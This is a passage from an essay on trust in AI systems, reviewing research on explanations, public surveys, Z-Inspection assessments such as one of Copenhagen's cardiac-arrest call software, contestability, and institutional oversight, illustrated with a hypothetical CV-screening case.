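An explanation can also win trust without being informative. Malin Eiband and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) with software that recommended meals. Participants who got a real explanation and those who got one with no useful content reported similar levels of trust. With only thirty participants, the result is suggestive at best. A much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), found that links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when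 the links were wrong or invented.

The most worrying effect is on decisions. Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people work with an AI that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as law school admission test questions (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2021). Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. The human-AI teams did no better with explanations than without them.

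Suppose the hiring software attributes Applicant 212's low score to "limited recent work experience". The explanation accurately describes how the software reached the score, but the software dropped ten years of jobs when it read the CV. A recruiter who reads only the explanation will probably feel reassured. Showing the extracted text beside the original CV is more useful because the recruiter can compare the two and spot the mistake in seconds.

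Defenders of transparency reasonably argue that it shouldn't be judged by how much trust it creates, because people who learn more about a bad system should trust it less. If honest explanations raised trust in a good screener by 20 points and lowered trust in a bad one by 20, the average change would be zero. A study of the two would seem to show that explanations don't work, even though they did what they should. Researchers can detect this only if they vary the quality of the system and report the results for good and bad systems separately.

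### Perceived trustworthiness

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of whether something deserves trust. In *Beyond the Checklist*, Donati, Inverardi and colleagues (2025) use this idea to criticise the practice of calling a machine trustworthy once it meets a fixed set of criteria. They point out that this judgement depends on the person and the setting as well as the system's properties.

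These judgements can be too harsh or too generous, partly because people may judge a system by how it treats them. Everett and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to think an AI's decision is unjust when it benefits them. An employer that used unfair hiring software and surveyed only the people it hired could therefore conclude that the software was widely trusted.

The public can have good reasons to disagree with an official assessment of an AI system. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, distinguish people who use such a system from people subject to its decisions, and both from those who build, buy or regulate it. The last group tends to apply formal criteria, which may not match what the others care about. In hiring, an auditor might compare shortlisting rates for men and women, while an applicant wants to know whether anybody will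 read the CV. If nobody will, the applicant can reasonably distrust the process even if the auditor approves the rates.

*Beyond the Checklist* goes further and argues that trustworthiness itself depends on context and the user, and changes as people interact with a system. This is plausible if it means a system has to do different things for different people, but not if it means a provider could make its system trustworthy through advertising.

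### Laws and institutions

The largest recent survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, but 66% used AI regularly. At least 20% therefore used AI regularly without being willing to trust it, so policymakers can't treat use as a sign of trust.

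Distrust did not make people careful, either. Asked about their work, 66% said they had relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes. These figures are self-reported, but people had no obvious reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

In the same survey, 70% thought AI needed regulation and only 43% considered existing laws adequate. In an earlier edition, published in 2023 and covering 17 countries, the strongest predictor of trust was people's confidence in institutions and in the laws and safeguards around AI. Three-quarters of its respondents also said assurance measures, such as independent checks and codes of conduct, would make them more willing to trust AI.

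This supports regulation less strongly than it may seem to. People who trust easily may trust both the government and AI, in which case a new law would change little. People are also poor at predicting what would change their minds. Comparisons between countries don't show a simple link between detailed rules and trust either. In the studies Everett and colleagues reviewed, people in Germany and Spain reported less trust in AI than people in Malaysia, although the EU has the more detailed AI law (its rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply).

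Other evidence suggests that people's trust in a system depends on who made or certified it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents and researchers built a tool for calculating personal carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed account of how the tool worked, but it had little effect on their trust. They trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it. In the study of seals by Wischnewski and colleagues, trust also depended on who issued the seal.

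These findings support the relational critics on one point, since the same label can mean different things to people with different experiences of the institution behind it. They also fit Ho and Caals's view that people depend on institutions to check what they can't check themselves.

### Imaginary jobs and imaginary money

Most of the label research relies on hypothetical scenarios. The Swiss participants did not apply for a job, nobody sent a CV to MyJob, and the German participants did not invest real money. Scharowski and colleagues cite work suggesting that people behave in real life much as they do in such scenarios, but someone with rent to pay may accept software that they would refuse in a survey.

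The questions also fit some people better than others. Asking about "willingness to use" makes sense for an employer choosing a product. Applicants don't make that choice, so it would be more useful to measure whether they apply at all, whether they notice mistakes and whether they complain.

A better experiment would use screeners whose error rates the researchers already knew. Independent auditors who did not know the error rates would decide which screeners earned a label. All the recruiters would choose a screener and use it on real applications, but only some would see the labels. The researchers could then count how often the labels led recruiters to a better screener, and how many misread CVs the recruiters still caught after choosing one.

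## Can assessment take relationships into account?

Critics of AI checklists want assessors to ask how an organisation treats people, whether those people can refuse to deal with it, and who set the standard it met. Several researchers have tried to turn this advice into procedures. These include people whom a technical test leaves out, but they take more time, and most of the evidence for them comes from the researchers who designed them.

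### Z-Inspection

In Z-Inspection, a team from several fields examines one AI system together with the organisation that owns it. The method began when a group of computer scientists tried to apply the 2019 European guidelines to a real system. They could judge its technical properties but not its medical or ethical ones. Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, describe how the process works now:

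1. Check the conditions. The team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results and whether it will leave out anyone important. Members must have no conflict of interest. In one case a company was already selling the system, so the team excluded its developers.
2. Choose the people. The ideal team has 10 to 20 members, including specialists in the field, engineers, lawyers, ethicists, and representatives of users and of the people affected.
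3. Write socio-technical scenarios. These describe who uses the system, in what setting, what each person expects and what could go wrong. Owners tend to control the story of how people will use their system, so the team asks them for claims it can verify.
4. Look for tensions between values, such as accuracy and fairness. Groups of specialists work separately at first, then compare notes. The team decides whether each tension is a true dilemma, a practical one that more data or better technology might solve, or a false one, where some option satisfies both values.
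5. Map the problems to the seven European requirements. Until this point the experts use their own words.
6. Recommend changes, which the owner is free to ignore.

A team using ALTAI, the European self-assessment list, starts with the requirements, while a Z-Inspection team starts with the situation and so can find problems that nobody has written a question about.

The mapping depends heavily on who does it. In an assessment of software that scored lung damage in COVID-19 patients, more than 40 experts listed over 50 problems, and different groups assigned similar problems to very different requirements. Vetter and colleagues consider this variety a strength. It does help a team find problems, but it also makes the number of problems listed under "fairness" a poor measure of how fair a system is.

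### Cardiac arrests in Copenhagen

In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) applied the method to software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. Dispatchers there had been missing about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%.

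On recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, the software took a median of 44 seconds to recognise a cardiac arrest, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. But in a randomised trial with 5,242 calls, dispatchers who saw the software's alerts did not recognise significantly more cardiac arrests than those who didn't, although the software on its own recognised more than the dispatchers did.

A team of about thirty people looked for the reason. Fewer than one in five alerts were correct, so dispatchers may have learned to ignore them. Dispatchers also could not tell why the software had raised an alert. They had helped design the alert's appearance, and may have preferred one that put little pressure on them.

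The team found other problems too. The software missed more cardiac arrests when callers spoke a language other than Danish or had a strong dialect. Callers did not know that software was listening. Ambulance crews had no structured way to tell dispatchers what they had found on arrival. Nobody had involved callers or patients in the design, on the grounds that the patients were clinically dead and the callers had no interest in what the dispatcher saw on the screen.

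An accuracy test could have revealed the language problem, but not the missing feedback from ambulance crews. But the most important finding, that the alerts had not helped, came from a conventional randomised trial, and the team's explanations for it were still hypotheses. Zicari and colleagues described the assessment as ongoing and reported no change to the software or its use.

The work took a lot of time. A later analysis of the same system, *To explain or not to explain?*, drew on four online workshops with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants. If each workshop lasted two hours, participants spent a combined 166 hours in the meetings alone.

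The requirement that claims be verifiable is probably the most useful part of the method. *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, a page on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results, credits what appears to be the same software with reducing undetected cardiac arrests by 43%. That figure seems to come from the study of recordings, in which no dispatcher could act on an alert. A team that asked for the evidence would have noticed the difference between detecting cardiac arrests in recordings and helping dispatchers detect them during live calls.

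The clearest change that Vetter and colleagues report came from another project. *Co-Design of a Trustworthy AI System in Healthcare* describes a tool that explains how neural networks classify images of skin lesions. Experts on the team disagreed about the tool, with good arguments on both sides, and the discussion led its owners to refine its main goal. Such a change is much easier to make during design than after a hospital has bought the product.

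More recently, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, assessed a Korean tool that shows which genes contribute most to a person's risk of type 2 diabetes. They judged it not yet ready for clinical use, partly because nobody had specified which medical decisions it should support. Even an accurate prediction of diabetes doesn't help a doctor who doesn't know what to do with it.

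*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) claims that Z-Inspection reveals ethical problems instead of hiding them behind "formal tick box compliance", and that it has increased stakeholders' trust. The first claim is plausible, because the method has no fixed set of answers to tick. The second relies on work by Zicari, one of the method's developers. An owner could still treat the assessment as a formality by inviting the team, ignoring its advice and advertising the visit. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the owner's good faith.

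### Letting affected people define the harms

An impact assessment is an attempt to predict a system's effects, usually before anyone uses it. The result depends on who decides what counts as an effect. Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), point out that the "impacts" organisations measure are stand-ins for the harms people experience, and can differ from them. For example, a provider of hiring software might measure a difference in selection rates, while a rejected applicant might describe three months of applications with no replies and no idea why.

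In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos tested a way of consulting the public by having 106 Americans write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect people and society, and explain why those effects mattered to them. The researchers used the stories to map the effects people hoped for and feared, and found that different groups expected different ones. This is good evidence that ordinary people can help define harms at a modest cost. It doesn't show that the participants' predictions were right or that a developer would act on them.

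HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, includes a process for engaging affected people. Beuthan and colleagues piloted HUDERIA on the diabetes tool. Because they had little time and few experts, they used AI to generate sample answers to its questions about risk. Some answers raised points the team's discussions had missed, but others were too general or didn't fit the case well, and the experts had to do a lot of further work.

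That is a reasonable way to get a first list of risks, but it does not replace asking patients, and the pilot's working groups consisted of specialists. If a company let a language model answer for the people affected, it could quickly complete a participatory assessment without consulting any of them.

The AI Act requires some deployers, including public bodies and banks that score people's credit, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Ordinary private employers don't have to do this assessment. Deployers that do must identify the groups the system is likely to affect and the harms those groups might suffer, but they don't have to consult those groups. The Act also tells the EU's AI Office to write a questionnaire for the assessment, which will make it easier to complete but probably also easier to do without thinking.

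### Contesting a decision

Contestability means people can challenge a decision and have someone with authority reconsider it. Redress means putting the harm right, for example by reopening an application or paying compensation.

EU data protection law lets people contest fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and demand human intervention. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. Applicant 212 could try a similar argument, since the software ranked the CV too low for the recruiter to open it.

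Human intervention can be a formality, though. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in favour of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic. An employer could similarly add a "request a review" button to its website and have a clerk confirm every rejection.

Even a good appeals process misses most mistakes if few people use it. American health insurance offers some unusually clear figures. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that private Medicare insurers partly or fully reversed 81.7% of the refusals that patients or doctors appealed in 2023, but that people appealed only 11.7% of refusals. So of every 1,000 refusals, people appealed 117 and insurers reversed about 96. If even 40% of the other 883 were also wrong, about 353 mistakes went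 uncorrected. (These refusals came from people as well as software, and the weakest cases probably never reached appeal.)

An employer can do better than wait for complaints. For each large vacancy, it could have a second recruiter read fifty randomly chosen rejected CVs without seeing the software's scores, and contact anyone the software had wrongly ranked low.

### Organised distrust

Democracies assume that people in power will sometimes fail, so they hold elections, divide powers and let courts overrule ministers instead of relying on finding politicians who deserve complete trust. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that citizens can trust such a system more because it builds distrust into its institutions.

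The legal scholar Johann Laux applied this idea to the people who supervise AI in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Supervisors may lack the skill to notice errors, or have reasons to overlook them. Laux therefore proposed six principles for designing oversight on the assumption that supervisors are fallible. In hiring, they might work like this:

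| Principle | Possible version in hiring |
|---|---|
| Justification | The employer explains why it ranks applicants at all, and why this recruiter can supervise the ranking |
| Periodic mandates | Permission to use the software ends after a year unless the employer renews it |
| Collective decisions | Two people review disputed rejections |
| Limited powers | The manager who bought the software does not judge complaints about it |
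| Accountability and access to courts | Applicants can take the employer's final answer to a court or regulator |
| Transparency | The employer publishes how many rejections it reviewed and reversed |

This is the most practical reply to people who have good reason to distrust an institution, because they don't have to change their minds first. Laux did not test the six principles together, but good evidence supports the general approach. In the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, random assignment, independent pay and repeat measurements made auditors more truthful without the need to recruit more honest ones.

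Organised distrust can become a formality too. A committee of two will not catch much if the junior member always agrees with the senior one. A second check also does not guarantee better decisions. In the Copenhagen trial, the alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests.

### Four principles for developers

Amugongo and colleagues, whose relational account of trust draws on the African philosophy of Ubuntu, want developers to build the relationship while they build the software. They propose four principles:

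- Communitarianism: the system should serve the whole community, especially its marginalised members, and the community should help decide what it is for.
- Respect for others: developers should protect people's dignity and take account of both their individual choices and their ties to others.
- Integrity: developers should act honestly and consistently, even where the law doesn't require it.
- Design publicity: developers should explain the system's goals and the reasons for its design from the start, instead of adding an explanation of its outputs later.

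They then work through two examples, a system that advises doctors on antibiotics and an AI tutor for schools in places such as South Africa and Namibia:

| Stage | Antibiotic advice | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Patients, doctors and pharmacists discuss how to balance fast treatment against antibiotic resistance | The community helps set the goal, which is to support teachers and not to replace them |
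| Collecting data | Communities help choose the data, and patients can control its reuse without penalty | Developers get consent and include indigenous languages |
| Design | Doctors and patients help design the explanations | Teachers, pupils and parents help plan the lessons, and the tutor does not shame pupils for mistakes |
| Evaluation | Participants agree on what success means, and also track delays and alert fatigue | People try to misuse the tutor, for example by relying too much on its grading |
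| Use | Doctors can see failure rates, and developers can go back to an earlier version | Developers audit the tutor and tell the community when it fails |

Amugongo and colleagues illustrated these steps but did not build either system or try the process with a real community, and they acknowledge that they offer no metrics for evaluating trust. Nobody yet knows whether the steps would produce better prescriptions, better lessons or more justified trust.

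Several of the steps, such as being able to restore an earlier version, are ordinary good engineering. Letting the community help set the goal is more distinctive. An AI tutor meant to replace teachers could pass every accuracy test and still damage the relationships that help children learn. But a developer who consults only a community's most prominent members may hear very little from the people with the most to lose.

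Amugongo and colleagues also think that trust should run in both directions. In *Beyond 'Our product is trusted!'*, a paper on healthcare, the political scientist Michael Strange similarly describes trust as a continuing negotiation, so a developer can never truthfully say it has finished earning it. He adds that developers often distrust users and see public involvement as an obstacle to innovation. He acknowledges that his evidence for this is anecdotal, but a workshop is unlikely to change much if the people running it think that way.

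### A scorecard for benevolence

In *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, Singh and Mayer try to measure some of what relational critics care about. They start from a well-known model in management research that Mayer helped develop in 1995. In this model, people judge someone's trustworthiness by ability (whether they are good at the task), benevolence (whether they care about the interests of the person judging them) and integrity (whether they follow acceptable values).

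The scorecard rates an AI system as part of the organisation that uses it. It pairs each of the three qualities with fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, giving a grid of twelve cells with questions in each. For a bank's mortgage software, one question in the cell for benevolence and transparency is whether the explanation helps the applicant succeed in future. The assessor can add up the answers by row or column.

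Rating benevolence and integrity separately can reveal conflicts that a single question about trust would hide. Suppose a bank's software favours married applicants. A married couple who disapprove of such discrimination might rate the software high for benevolence, since it helps them, but low for integrity.

Adding up the answers is less convincing, because trustworthiness in this model is a perception that depends on who is judging. If the employer gives its hiring software 7 out of 8 for benevolence and rejected applicants give it 2, the average of 4.5 matches neither view. The scorecard is better for finding disagreements than for settling them. Singh and Mayer present it partly as a roadmap for research and illustrate the questions with the mortgage example rather than results from a real bank.

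### Power, pay, comparison and speed

The most serious objection to participation is that it often gives people no power. Sherry Arnstein made this argument about American city planning in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), where she classed consultation without a guarantee of influence as tokenism. The welfare recipients who opposed Amsterdam's fraud software could only advise, and the city went ahead with it.

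Participants can have real power, though. In Germany, an employer with a works council, an elected body that represents employees, needs the council's consent for guidelines on selecting new staff. Since 2021 the law has explicitly extended this requirement to guidelines that AI helps to draw up. A works council can therefore block a rule that Amsterdam's advisers could only have criticised. But it represents current employees, whose interests may differ from those of Applicant 212.

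Participation is also work, and it is often unpaid. Vetter and colleagues report that Z-Inspection's experts volunteer their time, which protects their independence, but that the teams sometimes lacked qualified people to review code or test security. Volunteering is harder for people looking for a job or living on welfare. Paying ten recent applicants €100 for each of two half-days would cost an employer €2,000. The fee might make the applicants reluctant to criticise whoever pays it, so a trade union or public body should choose them and hand out the money.

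Expert time costs much more. If fifteen specialists each spent five days on an assessment at €400 a day, their time would cost €30,000. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that a provider would spend less than a quarter of that on complying with the AI Act for an average high-risk system.

Buyers may also object that they can't compare the results. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that markets need shared metrics and a clear indicator of trustworthiness so that companies can compete on it. Z-Inspection produces a report like a scientific peer review, and two teams could write very different reports about the same product. That inconsistency would be a serious weakness in a method for choosing between CV screeners. It matters less for questions about how an employer treats applicants, because the employer can't settle those by buying a different screener.

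Finally, these methods are slow. Van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues describe a Z-Inspection pilot with the Dutch province of Friesland that ran from May 2022 to January 2023. It examined a single system, which maps heathland from satellite images. A software company might release several versions of a product in that time.

The two kinds of question can follow different timetables. A provider should test every new version for misread CVs, but version 4.4 doesn't change who hears complaints or whether applicants can ask for a person to read their application. An employer could review those arrangements every two years, and sooner if it starts using the software for something new, such as interviewing people.

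### Z-Inspection for the CV screener

Suppose the employer in the hiring example asks for a Z-Inspection. The team has twelve members, including two recruiters, two recently rejected applicants, an employment lawyer, an engineer who doesn't work for the provider and someone from the works council. They work through what happened to Applicant 212, from the job advertisement to the rejection email, and ask each person involved what they knew and what they could have done.

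The log already shows that nobody opened the CV. A bias ratio shows how often the software selects different groups. The team might also find the following:

| What the team asks | What it might find | Why a log or bias ratio would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the recruiter read only thirty CVs? | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly | The log records which CVs she opened, but not her reasons |
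| Why does she rarely overrule the software? | She has to justify overruling a score in writing, but not following one | A low number of changes could also mean that the scores are good |
| Why do so few applicants complain? | They fear that complaining will hurt their next application | Few complaints can look like satisfaction |
| Who handles the complaints? | The manager who chose the software | Neither measure covers conflicts of interest |
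| Who has stopped applying? | Older workers who have heard that the software rejects them | People who never apply are not in the data |
| Does the employer need a ranking? | Five good questions might tell it more than a CV | Both measures take the ranking for granted |

The team would then map the bonus to human oversight, the complaints to accountability and the missing older applicants to fairness. It would also discuss the tension between filling the post quickly and considering everyone properly, though the employer may not have to choose between them. If it replaced CVs with five short questions about the job, a recruiter could read all 400 applications in under seven hours, at one minute each.

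The employer would still need the log and the statistics, because twelve people can't work out from the conversations how many CVs the software misreads or whether it ranks Black women lower than white men.

Before it starts, the team should ask the employer to agree in writing to publish the recommendations and answer each one within a month, with reasons for any it rejects. If the employer refuses, applicants will have some evidence of how it is likely to treat their complaints.
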